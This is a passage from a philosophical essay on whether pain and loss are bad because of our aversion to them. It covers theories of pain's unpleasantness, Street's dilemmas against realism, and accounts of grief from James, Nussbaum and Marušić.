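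The patients' indifference to threats may help to choose between these explanations. A raised fist causes no sensation that a person could want to be rid of, so losing a desire about sensations would not explain why they didn't flinch from it. Losing all concern for one's body would explain their indifference to both pain and threats. That favours Klein's explanation, and also Bain's suggestion that people with asymbolia may not care about their bodies in the way needed to experience injuries as bad for them. The support is modest, because a large brain injury can damage two separate abilities at once.

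Hot chilli looks like a better test. Capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, acts on nerve endings that also respond to harmful heat, but a curry doesn't burn the tongue. Heathwood loves vindaloo and his mother finds it painful. He thinks they may both have the same sensations, and that these are pleasant for him because he wants them and unpleasant for her because she doesn't. She would be wrong to insist that the sensations must be unpleasant for him just because they are for her.

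This is convincing for someone who simply enjoys the burn. Other chilli eaters say that it hurts and makes them sweat and gasp, and that this is the fun of it. If they want the burn for its own sake and also want it to stop, Heathwood can call it both pleasant and unpleasant. If they only want the excitement it causes, it is unpleasant, like the alcohol on the cut. Both descriptions seem possible, but we can't tell from people's reports which is right, and Heathwood needs to know that to decide whether the burn is unpleasant at all.

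For Bain, the mother's experience wrongly presents her mouth as being in a bad way. He must then say that the son's experience presents less badness, though his mouth burns as much. That could happen as someone learns that the burn is harmless, but illusions often persist even when we know better. Many people know that vindaloo won't injure them, and it still hurts them. On a command theory, the son's body orders him to stop as he reaches for another forkful, and it isn't clear why he should enjoy disobeying. The intrinsic-feel theorist must say that his sensation lacks the nasty quality of his mother's, so that the two don't feel quite the same thing, and nobody can check whether this is true.

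### Why take a painkiller?

A woman with a rotten tooth can't see a dentist until Monday, so she takes ibuprofen. She knows it won't treat the decay, but taking it is plainly sensible.

This is easy to explain if unpleasantness is an awful feeling or a sensation she wants not to have, because the tablet removes the sensation. It is harder to explain on the command theory, which says that the pain is a command to look after her tooth, because the tablet removes the command without her having obeyed it. Klein and Martínez can say that such commands are bad because they interfere with a person's other goals. Bain replies with the example of Stan, who is walking on a beach in the last minutes of his life and hoping to see the sun go down. In one version, he steps on a sharp stone, feels a brief, intense pain that does no damage, and misses the moment of sunset. In another, he misses it because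 he is distracted by a rustle in the bushes. Both events interfere equally with his goal, yet the version with the pain seems slightly worse for him.

Bain's critics turned the same example against him. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. If evaluativism is true, the unpleasantness of toothache consists in an experience that presents the state of the tooth as bad.
2. Being told that your tooth is in a bad state isn't bad in itself. Only the state of the tooth, and any upset the news causes, are bad.
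3. So an experience with the same message shouldn't be bad in itself either.
4. So taking a tablet just to get rid of it makes no more sense than shooting a messenger.

Bain replies partly by separating two motives. The unpleasantness of toothache motivates the woman to protect the tooth, for instance by chewing on the other side, but it doesn't by itself motivate her to take the tablet. For that, she must also want to be rid of the unpleasantness, as almost everybody does.

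Bain still has to explain why that desire is reasonable, and here he rejects the third step. Perceiving something differs from hearing about it. When you see a red cube, the colour seems to be right there in front of you, which it doesn't when someone tells you there is a red cube in the next room. Bain says that in pain you seem to encounter the bad state of your body directly, and he thinks this encounter is bad in itself. Imagining a toothache involves no such encounter and needn't be unpleasant. He admits that he can't explain *why* the encounter is bad, but adds that his critics can't explain why having a frustrated desire is bad either.

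Bain's reply deals well with the comparison to messengers but does less to explain what is special about pain. A man whose broken leg is completely numb can look at it and be horrified without it hurting. Bain could say that the man sees only the shape of the leg and merely judges it to be bad. But his account then needs an inner perception of badness that feels the way pain does, and an intrinsic-feel theorist will wonder what calling it a perception adds.

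Bain also doubts that Heathwood can explain the tablet as easily as it seems. Someone in agony might beg for the pain to stop. She has surely got what she asked for if morphine leaves her with pain that isn't at all unpleasant, but not if another drug replaces the pain with an equally unpleasant itch. Bain concludes that she wanted the *unpleasantness* to stop, whereas on Heathwood's theory the unpleasantness consists in her wanting the *pain* to stop. Heathwood can explain why she would complain about the itch, because she wants that sensation to stop too. The morphine is harder for him to explain, since he seems to have to say that it took away her desire without satisfying it.

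### The urge to pull away

The silenced mice reportedly kept jerking their paws away after they had largely stopped trying to escape. This suggests that the kind of impulse that jerked the cook's hand back from the pan is not part of unpleasantness on any of these theories. A felt urge to make the burning stop is a better candidate.

On Martínez's theory, that urge is part of the unpleasantness, since both come from the command. Mikhalevich notes that, of the kinds of theory Carruthers considers, only command theories hold that valence moves a creature directly. Heathwood's theory makes aversion part of unpleasantness, but whether this includes an urge depends on what desire is. If desire is a disposition to act, then anyone who finds a pain unpleasant is already disposed to do something about it. But someone could have Heathwood's thumbs-down attitude without being inclined to do anything.

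The other theories treat the urge to escape pain as an effect of its unpleasantness. Bain thinks that unpleasant pain motivates us without any further desire, and that it does so because it presents the body as being in a bad way. For Carruthers, valence influences action by informing the systems that make decisions. If unpleasantness is an intrinsic feel, a creature could in principle be in agony and have no urge to escape it. The mice would be in this state if silencing the neurons had removed only their drive.

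Graham discusses patients who are awake and aware but cannot act on any urge. They seem unresponsive, but when researchers ask them to imagine playing tennis, brain scans show that they are doing it. In the studies he cites, this was true of 17 to 19 per cent of patients diagnosed as vegetative. Graham thinks that such patients can probably feel pain and suffer from it. If one of them has a toothache, Martínez would say that her body keeps ordering her to do something she can't do. An intrinsic-feel theorist would say that the toothache could be just as awful for her without the order.

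## Whether pain is bad apart from our aversion to it

Suppose the cook reads some philosophy, decides that nothing is good or bad, and then burns her hand again. Most people would say that the new burn is just as bad as it would have been if she had not changed her mind. Realists about value often rely on cases like this. Skarsaune points out in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that Thomas Nagel treats the badness of particular pains as a model of an objective fact about value, and that Derek Parfit is as clear an example as any of a realist about the badness of pain.

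Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, goes further and claims that we observe this badness directly. She asks readers to imagine a scientist listing every quality found in conscious experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities are left, one of which can be described only as "good" or "positive" and the other only as "bad" or "negative". Rawlette concludes that some facts about how an experience feels are also facts about value. On her view, to be intrinsically bad (bad apart from any causes or effects) is simply to have that bad felt quality.

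Moore attacked definitions of this kind, and Rawlette replies to him. She says that "Not everything pleasant is good" makes sense because "good" can mean useful, or good all things considered. But if someone told us that unpleasant feelings were intrinsically good in every way, she argues, we would wonder whether he was talking about the same feelings. We probably would, but we would also be puzzled by someone who said that fire was cold in every way, and "fire is hot" isn't obviously true by definition. Our puzzlement shows that the badness of pain is very hard to deny, which Moore could accept.

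### Street's two dilemmas

Street's argument from evolution is called the Darwinian dilemma because realists must say either that our evaluative judgements match the truth about value by an extraordinary coincidence, or that an ability to perceive value helped our ancestors survive. She prefers to explain these judgements by their usefulness, much as one would explain the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

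A realist might suggest that our ability to perceive value is a by-product of some other ability, as our talent for astrophysics presumably is. Street replies that perceiving independent truths about value would take a highly specialised ability, and that such abilities don't arise by accident, just as the human eye didn't arise as a side effect of something unrelated to seeing. If the ability grew out of a simpler ability to perceive value, the realist still has to explain where the simpler one came from.

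Pain seems to give the realist a reply to Street's evolutionary argument. Evolution explains why we feel pain when something damages our bodies, so if pain is bad by its nature, evolution has made us aware of at least one thing that really is bad. Street answers with a separate argument, the Pain Dilemma. She considers only the claim that a person's pain gives *that person* a reason to avoid, lessen or stop it, because she thinks this is the hardest realist claim to attack.

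The argument begins with a proposed definition, on which a pain is a sensation that the creature having it unreflectively takes to count in favour of making it stop. A bear in a trap can meet this condition without having any opinions, since it only has to feel distress or a push to get away. Street compares the reaction to Juliet's love for Romeo. "Juliet's beloved" refers to Romeo himself, not to Romeo plus her love, but he wouldn't be her beloved if she didn't love him. Likewise, the word "pain" refers to the sensation, but the sensation wouldn't be a pain without the reaction. The realist can reject this definition or accept it:

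1. Suppose the realist rejects it. Then a person could have a pain without minding it, or could even enjoy it as people enjoy the sensations of a massage.
2. Imagine a patient with a broken leg. Medication has stopped the sensation in his leg from bothering him at all, and then a new drug makes him enjoy it.
3. The realist has to say that the sensation still gives him a reason to end it. Street finds this implausible. The patient should let his leg heal because he needs to walk, but the fact that healing will end a sensation he enjoys is a small point *against* it.
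4. If the realist insists, the Darwinian dilemma returns. A creature that relished the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants, so evolution would have led us to think such sensations bad whether or not they were.
5. Suppose the realist accepts the definition instead. Then nothing is a pain unless the creature having it is unreflectively against it. The badness of pain therefore depends on an evaluative attitude, which is what realists deny.

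The patient is a persuasive example, but the last step of the argument is less secure. Pain might require an aversion without being bad *because* of it, just as homesickness requires having had a home, though having had one isn't what makes homesickness bad. Street can reply that the drugs changed only the patient's reaction and the badness disappeared, so the reaction must have been at least part of what made the sensation bad. But the drugs may also have changed how the leg feels to him. Rawlette thinks that ordinary pain contains a feeling of badness besides the stinging or throbbing, and would presumably say the drugs removed it. So she can agree with Street that the patient has no reason to end the sensation, but deny that his earlier pain was bad because he was against it.

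### What realists were claiming

Skarsaune objects that the Pain Dilemma conflates four mental states: disliking a sensation, feeling pushed to get rid of it, believing one has a reason to get rid of it, and believing it is bad. The phrase "count in favour" in Street's definition suggests a belief about reasons, but she explains it as a felt push. She describes the realist who rejects the definition as allowing that people might not *dislike* pain, which sounds absurd, and the realist who accepts it as admitting that pain involves taking something to be *bad*, which sounds like a large concession.

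According to Skarsaune, pain can't require beliefs about reasons or value, because animals that lack such concepts can still be in pain. It may well require dislike, but he thinks realists never denied this. Nagel writes that we feel involuntary aversion towards physical pain. Parfit, writing after Street's article appeared, says that our disliking a present sensation makes it painful, or is part of what its painfulness consists in. Both still regard the badness of pain as objective. Skarsaune therefore defines realism as the view that facts about value are independent of our *beliefs or judgements*. On this definition, a realist about pain holds that the cook is mistaken if she judges, while in agony, that her agony isn't bad, and the Pain Dilemma doesn't threaten that view.

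Much of the dispute is therefore about how to define realism. Street says at the start of her article that a realist, as she uses the term, takes value to be independent of our desires and unreflective tendencies as well as our judgements. Skarsaune admits that she is open about this, but objects that few real opponents fit her description. He seems right about Nagel and Parfit, but his own definition makes realism compatible with much of what Street believes. Someone could be a realist in his sense and hold that the burn is bad precisely because the cook is averse to it. Street's definition is more useful for assessing the constitution claim, which is about desire and aversion rather than opinion.

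Skarsaune also has an answer to the Darwinian dilemma. If pain is usually bad for the person who has it, then starving, breaking a leg and being shunned are bad because they are painful. Evolution made them painful, and the pain led us to believe that they are bad, so our beliefs are true without anyone having had to perceive a value that was already there. If pain isn't usually bad, then many ordinary beliefs are false, such as the belief that it is better to have root-canal surgery with an anaesthetic. A realist's theory would imply that these beliefs are false, but that is no objection to the theory, because in this case they are false.

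This shows that a realist can explain how our beliefs about pain could be true without appealing to luck or a special power of perception. But it gives us no reason to believe the assumption that pain is usually bad, since creatures with our history would believe it whether or not it was true. Skarsaune accepts this limit, since he defends only the conditional claims.

### Whether anyone can observe badness

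If Rawlette is right, observation supports the assumption. She has to show that the badness of pain is a felt quality, and not just a tendency to avoid certain sensations. She points out that the body can pull away by reflex without conscious pain, and that newborns feel pain without being able to plan an escape. She also cites Paul Brand, who worked with people who had lost all feeling in their hands and feet to leprosy. Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned patients when they were about to injure themselves, but the patients often carried on despite the warnings. His team then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients switched it off.

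Rawlette concludes that the brain needs a marker of harm that is both felt and motivating, and that it uses something intrinsically bad as this marker. Brand's work is good evidence that pain motivates people in a way that information alone does not. But Heathwood thinks that unpleasant pain involves a desire for it to stop, and Martínez thinks that it involves a command. Both would expect the same result, since anyone averse to a sensation would want to switch it off.

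The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticises a wider family of arguments, which he calls "meta-ethical hedonism". They share the idea that we know so directly how our own pleasures and pains feel that the usual doubts about knowledge of value don't apply to them. For the sake of argument, he grants that a person looking at a tomato can't be wrong about how red looks to her, and that a person in pain can't be wrong about how the pain feels. He then asks what anyone could learn about value from this.

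Suppose first that badness is non-natural, something over and above every fact about how the world is. Then someone could know exactly how a burn feels, which is one of those facts, without knowing that it is bad. In a dialogue Carlsmith writes about pleasure, a nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good and that she can't be wrong about this, but says she never agreed that it *is* good. She could likewise agree that a burn feels bad without agreeing that it is bad. Carlsmith also points out that if non-natural goodness belonged to eating bricks instead of to pleasure, all our experiences and convictions would be the same.

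Rawlette avoids this problem because she thinks that badness is part of the natural world. But she still needs to establish which natural property "bad" stands for. Carlsmith tests her answer with a story about Phoebe, a physicist who has refused in writing to enter a machine that would give her pleasant illusions. A neighbour drugs her and puts her in it. Wendell, who sees this, is sure that it is wrong however much she enjoys the machine. He is also sure that the pleasure of his hot bath is good. A hedonist tells him to trust only the judgement about the bath, because he is directly acquainted with its pleasantness. But this is a reason to discard his other judgement only if "good" means "pleasant", and Wendell can't learn what "good" means just from experiencing the pleasure of the bath.

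Rawlette's best reply probably draws on the scientist's list. She could say that the scientist isn't commenting on the quality of pain when he writes "bad", because no other word describes it accurately. She also thinks that without pleasure and pain we would have no idea what it means for something to be intrinsically good or bad. However, people often describe an experience with a word that needn't be literally true of it, as when they call a fridge's noise menacing although the fridge threatens no one. Rawlette also allows the scientist to write "negative", which needn't imply that anything is wrong, as with the negative terminal of a battery. Her claim about where our idea of badness comes from is more plausible, but a concept can apply to much more than the things we first learned it from, just as numbers apply to much more than the fingers on which children may learn to count.

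Carlsmith seems right that the experience of pain can't establish Rawlette's definition. He doesn't show that the definition is false, and he grants that our conviction that pain is bad is unusually strong. He also takes seriously what he calls the "mystery view". If consciousness is more than a physical process, we know about it in some way that nobody can yet explain, and perhaps we know about value in a similarly unexplained way. He thinks the mystery view would support Wendell's judgement about Phoebe as much as any judgement about pain.

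### A bad state of the body, or a bad combination

In *Bad by Nature*, Massin defines a pain as an episode in a person's body, rather than an experience, that is bad for that person in a particular way. It is bad in itself, not because of its effects, though it may still be good all things considered. Many philosophers think that pain is always bad, but few make badness part of the definition of pain. Similarly, people who think that knowledge is always good rarely define knowledge as something good.

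Massin gives two main reasons for the definition. First, people don't feel a burn's badness in addition to its painfulness, which suggests that the two are the same. Second, it is hard to say what the pain of a nearly frozen foot has in common with the pain of a sunburned back, except that both are bad for the person who has them.

Massin distinguishes pain from suffering, which is an emotion about pain. In his view, suffering is the correct response to pain, as fear is to danger, and it is a mistake to enjoy a pain or be indifferent to it. He can therefore reject Street's verdict on the man with the broken leg by saying that the man still has a pain and that the drug makes him respond to it wrongly. But we can explain why indifference to danger is a mistake by pointing out that the person may be killed. The broken leg may well harm the man, but Street has already counted that harm separately.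 Massin needs something besides that harm to be bad for the man, even though it doesn't trouble him in any way.

Phantom pain is a bigger difficulty. Suppose a woman feels agony in an amputated foot. Massin says that she has no pain in her foot, because she has no foot, but that she really is suffering, just as someone who hallucinates a tarantula really is afraid. Her condition is surely as bad for her as similar agony in a real foot. If her suffering alone can make it that bad, it is unclear how much of the badness of ordinary pain comes from the state of the body.

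Swenson (2006), in *Pain and Value*, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks a pain is a sensation together with the person's whole reaction to it, which can include fear, dislike, an urge to escape, and thoughts about what the pain means. On his "aversion theory", all the elements of this reaction together make the pain bad, whereas other theories explain its badness by one element, such as the dislike or the urge. The name is slightly misleading, since the reaction includes much more than aversion.

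In Swenson's example, one person slices through a tomato into his hand, while another feels the first cut of a long operation without an anaesthetic. The two sensations might be identical, but the surgical patient's pain is much worse because it contains so much fear. Massin could reply that the two pains are equally bad and that the surgical patient suffers more. It is hard to see how any case could decide between these descriptions. If a woman stops worrying about her headache because a scan has ruled out a tumour, she is better off by the same amount whether we say that her pain has become less bad or that she is suffering less from it. Either way, her attitudes affect how badly off she is.

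Swenson also thinks that many pains are bad in a way that dislike doesn't explain. Imagine holding your hand in a pot of water while someone slowly brings it to the boil and threatens to kill your child if you take it out. Your hand seems to pull itself away, you can't think about anything else, and eventually you invent excuses for letting the child die. Pain like this takes away the control over thoughts and movements that a person needs for autonomy, close relationships and most other good things. A mild toothache doesn't do this, however much its sufferer dislikes it. Someone who holds the constitution claim would have to explain the loss of control by what the person wants from her life as a whole, since her aversion to the heat is not enough.

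### Bad for the sufferer, and bad for everyone

When a cook burns her hand and hates the feeling, Street, Skarsaune and Rawlette can all agree that the pain is bad for her and gives her some reason to stop it, whether or not she believes this at the time. They can also agree that a sensation would not be bad in itself if it didn't feel bad to her and she didn't dislike it, though Massin would disagree.

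Skarsaune's realist and Street still disagree about some cases. Suppose an ascetic hates the feeling of a burn as much as anyone, but judges after long reflection that her own pain gives her no reason to avoid it, and this judgement fits everything else she values. The realist must say that she is wrong. On Street's view, only her own attitudes could make her wrong, though these include her hatred of the burn. Many people will side with the realist, but it is hard to tell whether they are assessing her judgement or imagining being burned themselves.

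Even if the ascetic is wrong, it doesn't follow that anyone else has a reason to help her. Skarsaune distinguishes being bad *for someone* from being bad "full stop". If her pain were bad full stop, everyone would have a reason to prevent it if they could. For example, rat poison is bad for rats, but few people with rats in the kitchen think this gives them a reason to keep the rats away from it.

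Rawlette offers three arguments that pain gives everyone such a reason. She says that her own pain *feels* like something that anyone who can help ought to stop, though other people may not find this in their pains. She also says that the bad feeling doesn't refer to any particular person who must act. But a shopping list with "milk" on it doesn't refer to anyone either, and it doesn't follow that everyone should buy milk. Her third argument is better. If a person's identity over time consists only of connections between experiences, desires and beliefs, it is hard to see why those connections should give the cook a reason to prevent her own pain next year but not a stranger's. However, someone who accepted this could conclude that she has less reason than she thought to care about her own future.

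In *Evolution and utilitarianism*, Jaquet (2018) suggests that the two kinds of badness may have different sources. He starts from an argument by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who hold that reason shows us everyone's well-being matters equally. They think evolution is unlikely to have produced this belief, because people who act on it will sometimes sacrifice their own vital interests for strangers. Guy Kahane objected that the principle is empty until we know what is good or bad for people, and that evolution shaped our beliefs about that. Jaquet replies that pain is bad for the sufferer because she dislikes it, while the principle of equal concern is true whatever anyone's attitudes are.

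On this view, the constitution claim could be true of the cook's burn even though a stranger's reason to fetch cold water doesn't depend on what the stranger wants. But the principle of equal concern still needs support. Even if it didn't come from evolution, that is no reason to think it true, since the belief that pain is good presumably didn't come from evolution either.

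## Loss and grief

A burn starts to hurt almost at once, but a loss can go unnoticed until the news arrives. Martha Nussbaum, in *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, tells how she flew home from Dublin after her mother became dangerously ill in hospital. When she landed she phoned the hospital, and a nurse told her that her mother had died twenty minutes before. (She later told the website Daily Stoic that the story was "a constructed philosophical exemplum", so it is safer to treat it as an example than as a memoir.)

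During those twenty minutes the daughter had already lost her mother. She was not yet grieving, because she was still moving between hope and fear, and did not yet judge that her mother was gone. Losing someone, feeling the loss and judging it bad can occur separately in other ways too. A living soldier's parents may grieve for days because the army has confused him with another man. A widower may know exactly what he has lost and feel nothing at the funeral, then break down a week later when he finds his wife's glasses in the car.

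The daughter did not yet feel the loss, so a defender of the constitution claim has to appeal to her standing desire that her mother live, as in the case of the brother at sea.

### Grief as a feeling and grief as a judgement

William James argued in *What is an Emotion?* (1884) that bad news changes the body directly, and that sorrow is our feeling of those changes as they happen. This reverses the common-sense order, in which we cry because we are sorry. James asked readers to imagine a strong emotion and then take away every bodily sensation of it. Grief without the tears, the sobs and the pang in the breastbone, he argued, would be only "a feelingless cognition that certain circumstances are deplorable".

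James knew that imagination could not settle the matter. A person who had lost all bodily sensation but still had strong emotions would refute him, and he discussed a possible example in a postscript. Professor Strümpell, a German doctor, had a fifteen-year-old patient, a shoemaker's apprentice, who felt nothing inside or outside his body and could use only one eye and one ear. The boy showed grief when someone served him a dish he used to love and he realised he could no longer taste it. Strümpell told James that the boy had also been angry and afraid. James replied that the boy might have shown grief without feeling it, since nobody had asked him whether he felt it. That is possible, but the case still counts somewhat against James, because the boy had such an understandable reason to grieve.

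Nussbaum holds that grief is a judgement. Following the ancient Stoics, she divides judging into two stages, in which something appears to be so and one then accepts that it is. On the plane, the thought that her mother was lost kept appearing to her, but she could neither accept nor reject it. She accepted it at the bedside, and that acceptance *was* the grief. The judgement had to include her mother's importance to her, because accepting merely that a woman called Betty Craven was dead could at most have caused grief.

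Nussbaum argues that a flutter in the stomach is not about anyone, whereas her grief was about her mother. She could not tell from the flutter alone whether she was feeling grief or fear. She also says nobody would conclude that she wasn't grieving if her pulse had stayed below sixty all day. This shows that grief does not require a fast pulse, but James was imagining someone with no bodily feelings at all. Nussbaum thinks that a daughter who calmly told the nurses she was fine would be in denial, and so would not really have accepted the loss. This makes her theory hard to test, as Bramble's is when he says that people who act on a temptation must briefly have thought it good.

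Metapsychology's review of *Upheavals of Thought*, where Nussbaum developed her theory, discusses a woman whose grief for a violent and abusive partner seems to conflict with the values she sincerely professes. The reviewer thinks Nussbaum can deal with the case, presumably by allowing that people hold conflicting judgements. James could explain the grief more simply, since the woman's body may respond to her partner's absence whatever she thinks of him.

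The two theories differ on what happens when grief fades. Suppose a man's mother died ten years ago. He still judges that she mattered enormously to him and that her death was terrible, but he no longer cries or feels the pang. On James's theory, his grief is over and only the cold judgement remains. On Nussbaum's theory, he would still grieve as much as he did then if his judgement were exactly the same, so something in it must have changed.

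### Separated voles and losing bets

Animals can respond strongly to separation, presumably without thinking about what is central to their lives. In 2009 Oliver Bosch and colleagues studied prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. They housed male voles for five days with either a new female or a brother, then took the companion away from half of each group. Four days later, the males that had lost a female were more passive in stressful tests, such as swimming in a container with no way out. Males that had lost a brother showed no such change. Losing a female also raised the males' stress hormone levels. When the researchers infused a drug that blocks part of the brain's stress system, the separated males were no longer more passive, though they were still bonded to the female.

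It is unclear how much the voles' response resembles grief. A vole that floats instead of struggling may be despondent or may be saving energy. The missing females were still alive, so the experiment tested the effects of separation, and a vole may not understand the difference between an absent partner and a dead one. The experiment does give good evidence that a body can respond to the loss of one particular companion, and that a drug can weaken this response without destroying the attachment.

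Experiments on human beings have mostly used money. Economists and psychologists use "loss aversion" for a tendency to give a possible loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose a woman can bet on a fair coin. She loses £100 if it lands tails and wins some amount *G* if it lands heads. If she gives losses twice the weight of gains, the bet is worth this much to her:

½ × *G* − ½ × 2 × £100 = ½*G* − £100

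This is above zero only if *G* is more than £200. Someone who weighed losses and gains equally would accept any *G* above £100. Alexander Brown and colleagues combined about 600 published estimates in 2024 and found that the average weight on losses was a little under two.

In 2010, Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs tested whether this extra weight depends on the amygdala. They offered even-chance bets to two women in whom a rare genetic disease had destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain, and to healthy people of similar age and education. The healthy participants typically accepted a bet only when the possible gain was well above the possible loss. The two women showed no such loss aversion, although they still responded normally to changes in the expected winnings and in the spread of outcomes.

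In a 2015 double-blind study, Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues gave healthy volunteers propranolol, which blocks some of the effects of adrenaline, on one day and a placebo on another. Propranolol reduced loss aversion without changing people's general attitude to risk. But the reduction depended on people's initial loss aversion and on their body mass, which affects how strong a fixed dose is. An effect that depends on two such conditions needs to be replicated in a larger group, and two patients are too few to show what amygdala damage usually does.

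The loss aversion these studies measured may also depend partly on the selection of bets. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart reported in 2015 that they could make loss aversion disappear by offering people gains and losses over the same range, and reverse it by making the range of losses wider. The studies with patients and propranolol still suggest that bodily arousal affects how people weigh losses, as a defender of the origin claim would expect.

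Experiments on loss aversion are much weaker evidence about bereavement than about financial choices. The participants were choosing whether to risk a loss, whereas a mourner has already lost someone. Finding £100 also makes up for losing £100, but having another daughter does not make up for the death of one. A person could treat gains and losses of money equally and still be devastated by a death.

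### Frustrated desires and satisfied aversions

If a loss is bad because of what someone is for or against, it could be bad because it leaves a desire unfulfilled or because the person is averse to what has happened. Heathwood (2022) compares these explanations in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*. On the frustration account, it is bad for a person to want something that is not so. The aversion account locates the badness in being averse to something that is so, which Heathwood calls "aversion satisfaction".

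Shelly Kagan doubts that an unfulfilled desire is bad in itself. He thinks it is bad only in comparison with an alternative. *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (Mathison 2018) illustrates the difference with the example of someone who sets out for an ice cream and is stopped by excruciating back pain. Missing the pleasure of the ice cream leaves him worse off than he might have been, but the pain is also bad in itself.

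Heathwood replies by comparing a cloudy day when a person doesn't care about the weather with one when she longs for sunshine. The first day is neutral for her as far as weather goes. The second seems worse than neutral, so it must contain something bad in itself. This could equally be her frustrated desire for sunshine or her aversion to the cloud, since anyone who longs for sunshine probably also hates the cloud.

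Heathwood separates aversion from frustrated desire by imagining a creature so simple that it can think only about what is in front of it. It tastes something foul and is averse to the taste, but it can't want the taste to be absent, because it can't think of anything absent. The taste is surely bad for it, which is good evidence that aversion can make things go badly without a frustrated desire. The argument assumes that aversion is a felt attitude. If being averse to a taste only means being disposed to get rid of it, the creature is disposed to bring about the taste's absence and in that sense desires that absence. Heathwood accepts that the two accounts are then equivalent. The felt attitude seems more relevant to grief, since a mourner can do nothing to bring the dead person back.

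A harder case for the aversion account is a train passenger who hears a rumour that the company will hand out free beer. He would love one, but he is so even-tempered that he doesn't mind when none comes. Heathwood admits that the passenger at first seems slightly worse off than if he hadn't wanted a beer at all, which suggests that frustrated desire is bad too. Heathwood then considers a shirt label that he hates feeling against his neck. On days when he can't feel it, he is no better off than a man who never minds labels. If avoiding what one hates isn't good in itself, then perhaps missing what one wants isn't bad in itself. Heathwood tentatively prefers the aversion account, as does Mathison.

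Neither account applies easily to the woman who died in her sleep while her brother was at sea. She no longer wants or hates anything, and Heathwood deliberately leaves aside desires about times other than the present. On Kagan's contrast, her death may contain nothing that is bad in itself for her and still deprive her of thirty good years. A comparative loss of that size can be far worse than a burn. A defender of the constitution claim can add that those years would have been good because she would have wanted what they contained. The best answer to who suffers a loss that nobody feels seems to be that she does, because she misses out on what she would otherwise have had.

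### A pill for mourners

The brother's loss is easier to explain. He wanted his sister to be alive and was averse to her being dead, so on either account her death was bad for him throughout the month before he heard. Suppose he then comes home, learns the truth, and takes a pill that stops him minding.

If the pill only calms his body, he stops sobbing but still wants his sister back and still hates her being dead. James would have to say the pill has ended all or most of his grief. Her death is still bad for him on both the frustration and aversion accounts. He is rather like Bosch's voles after the drug removed their passivity but left the bond intact.

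A more selective pill could remove his aversion and leave his desire. He would still be delighted to see his sister walk in, but he wouldn't mind that she never will. Her death would still be bad for him on the frustration account, but not on the aversion account. Most of us can hardly imagine wanting a sister back without minding her absence, so if the frustration account seems right here, we may be putting the aversion back into the story without noticing, as with the beer.

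A pill that removed both attitudes would be a problem for both accounts. They would imply that the brother was now like the person who doesn't care about the weather, and that his sister's death was no longer bad in itself for him. When drugs remove all dislike of a sensation, as with Street's patient, they plausibly remove its badness. It is much less plausible that the pill would remove the brother's loss. Most people would say that he has still lost exactly what he lost before but can no longer see it.

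A defender of the constitution claim could say that the desires the brother had before the pill still count. But people drop desires all the time, and a forty-year-old accountant is not badly off just because he wanted to be an astronaut when he was six. The defender could appeal instead to what a fully informed version of the brother would want for him. But that version might well recommend the pill, since it would spare him months of misery.

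The comparative answer works better. If his sister had lived, he would have gone on loving her and enjoying her company, so he is worse off than he would have been, whatever he feels now. But suppose the pill also helps him make a new friend whose company he enjoys just as much. He is then no worse off by that comparison, but many people will still think there has been a loss. They must be judging either that his sister's life mattered apart from what he got from it, or that he is failing to respond to something he has reason to care about. The constitution claim can allow for the first judgement, because his sister wanted to live, but it has more difficulty with the second, because he no longer has the attitude that would give him the reason.

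### Grief that fades

Even without the pill, grief often fades gradually. In *Do Reasons Expire?*, Marušić (2018) writes that his mother died suddenly at fifty-five. He expected to grieve for the rest of his life, but within a few weeks he was living much as before. He cites the psychologist George Bonanno, who found that most bereaved people recover faster than they expect, usually with no hidden grief. Marušić finds this puzzling. His reason for grieving was that his mother had died. She is still dead, and she still matters to him, yet it doesn't seem wrong that he has stopped grieving.

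People often say that a mourner has reason to grieve less because she has children to look after and a job to do. Marušić thinks that these facts show only that it would be useful to grieve less. A man may sleep better if he believes that his business is sound, but that is no evidence that the business is sound. Similarly, the demands of work don't make a mother's death any less worth grieving over.

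Nussbaum has a different answer, which Marušić quotes from her later work. When her mother died, the news disrupted many of her expectations, such as seeing her mother at Thanksgiving and phoning her at the end of a busy day. Over the years she revised those expectations, and her judgement that her mother *is* an important part of her flourishing became a judgement that she *was*. This change is how Nussbaum's theory can allow grief to fade.

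Marušić accepts that both changes happen but doubts that they explain enough. Getting used to a death removes the shock, but he was grieving mainly over his mother's death itself. She did come to play a smaller part in his life, but his love for her lasted much longer than his grief. He also wonders why her smaller part isn't a further reason to grieve. When she missed the birth of her grandchildren, her absence seemed like one more loss.

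Philosophers disagree partly about whether grief is centred on the mourner or on the person who died. Atkins, in *Empathy for the Dead*, attributes the first view to Nussbaum and the second to Marušić. If grief is about the gap a death leaves in the mourner's life, it can reasonably lessen as the gap closes. If it is about the dead person, nothing that happens in the mourner's life makes the death any less bad. Most grief seems to be about both. In a later essay, *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?*, Marušić describes grief as a "double vision" of the bereaved and the dead, and thinks this helps to explain how people move on.

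According to Marušić, Dan Moller takes the bleaker view that resilience is a kind of blindness to how much we have lost. Both philosophers discuss a passage in which Proust describes dreading the loss of people he loves, and dreading even more a time when the loss will not hurt. On Moller's view, Proust is right to dread that time, because the person he will become will fail to see something true.

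Someone who stops grieving may still recognize the loss. A joke doesn't become less funny because a man has heard it ten times and no longer laughs. A fact can make a feeling appropriate without requiring anyone to have the feeling for as long as the fact lasts. Marušić could reply that nobody loves a joke as a son loves his mother, and that a son who felt nothing an hour after her death would seem to be missing something, unlike the man who no longer laughs. That is fair, but it suggests only that some grief is called for, not how much or for how long.

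### Whether to want the pain gone

Proust's dread suggests that a mourner may want to keep the pain. Troy Jollimore has argued that the mourner may also have good reason to keep it. In *But What Kind of Badness?*, Hookom (2011) uses Jollimore's argument to challenge the view that every pain is bad in itself and gives everyone some reason to reduce it.

Jollimore imagines Melissa, who is normal except that she can't grieve. When her friend Bob dies, she says that she will miss him but that life is short, that new friends will provide whatever he provided, and that she already has more than enough friends. Jollimore thinks she doesn't understand what it is to lose a friend. His argument runs roughly as follows:

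1. Fully acknowledging the death of someone you love partly consists in feeling the pain of grief.
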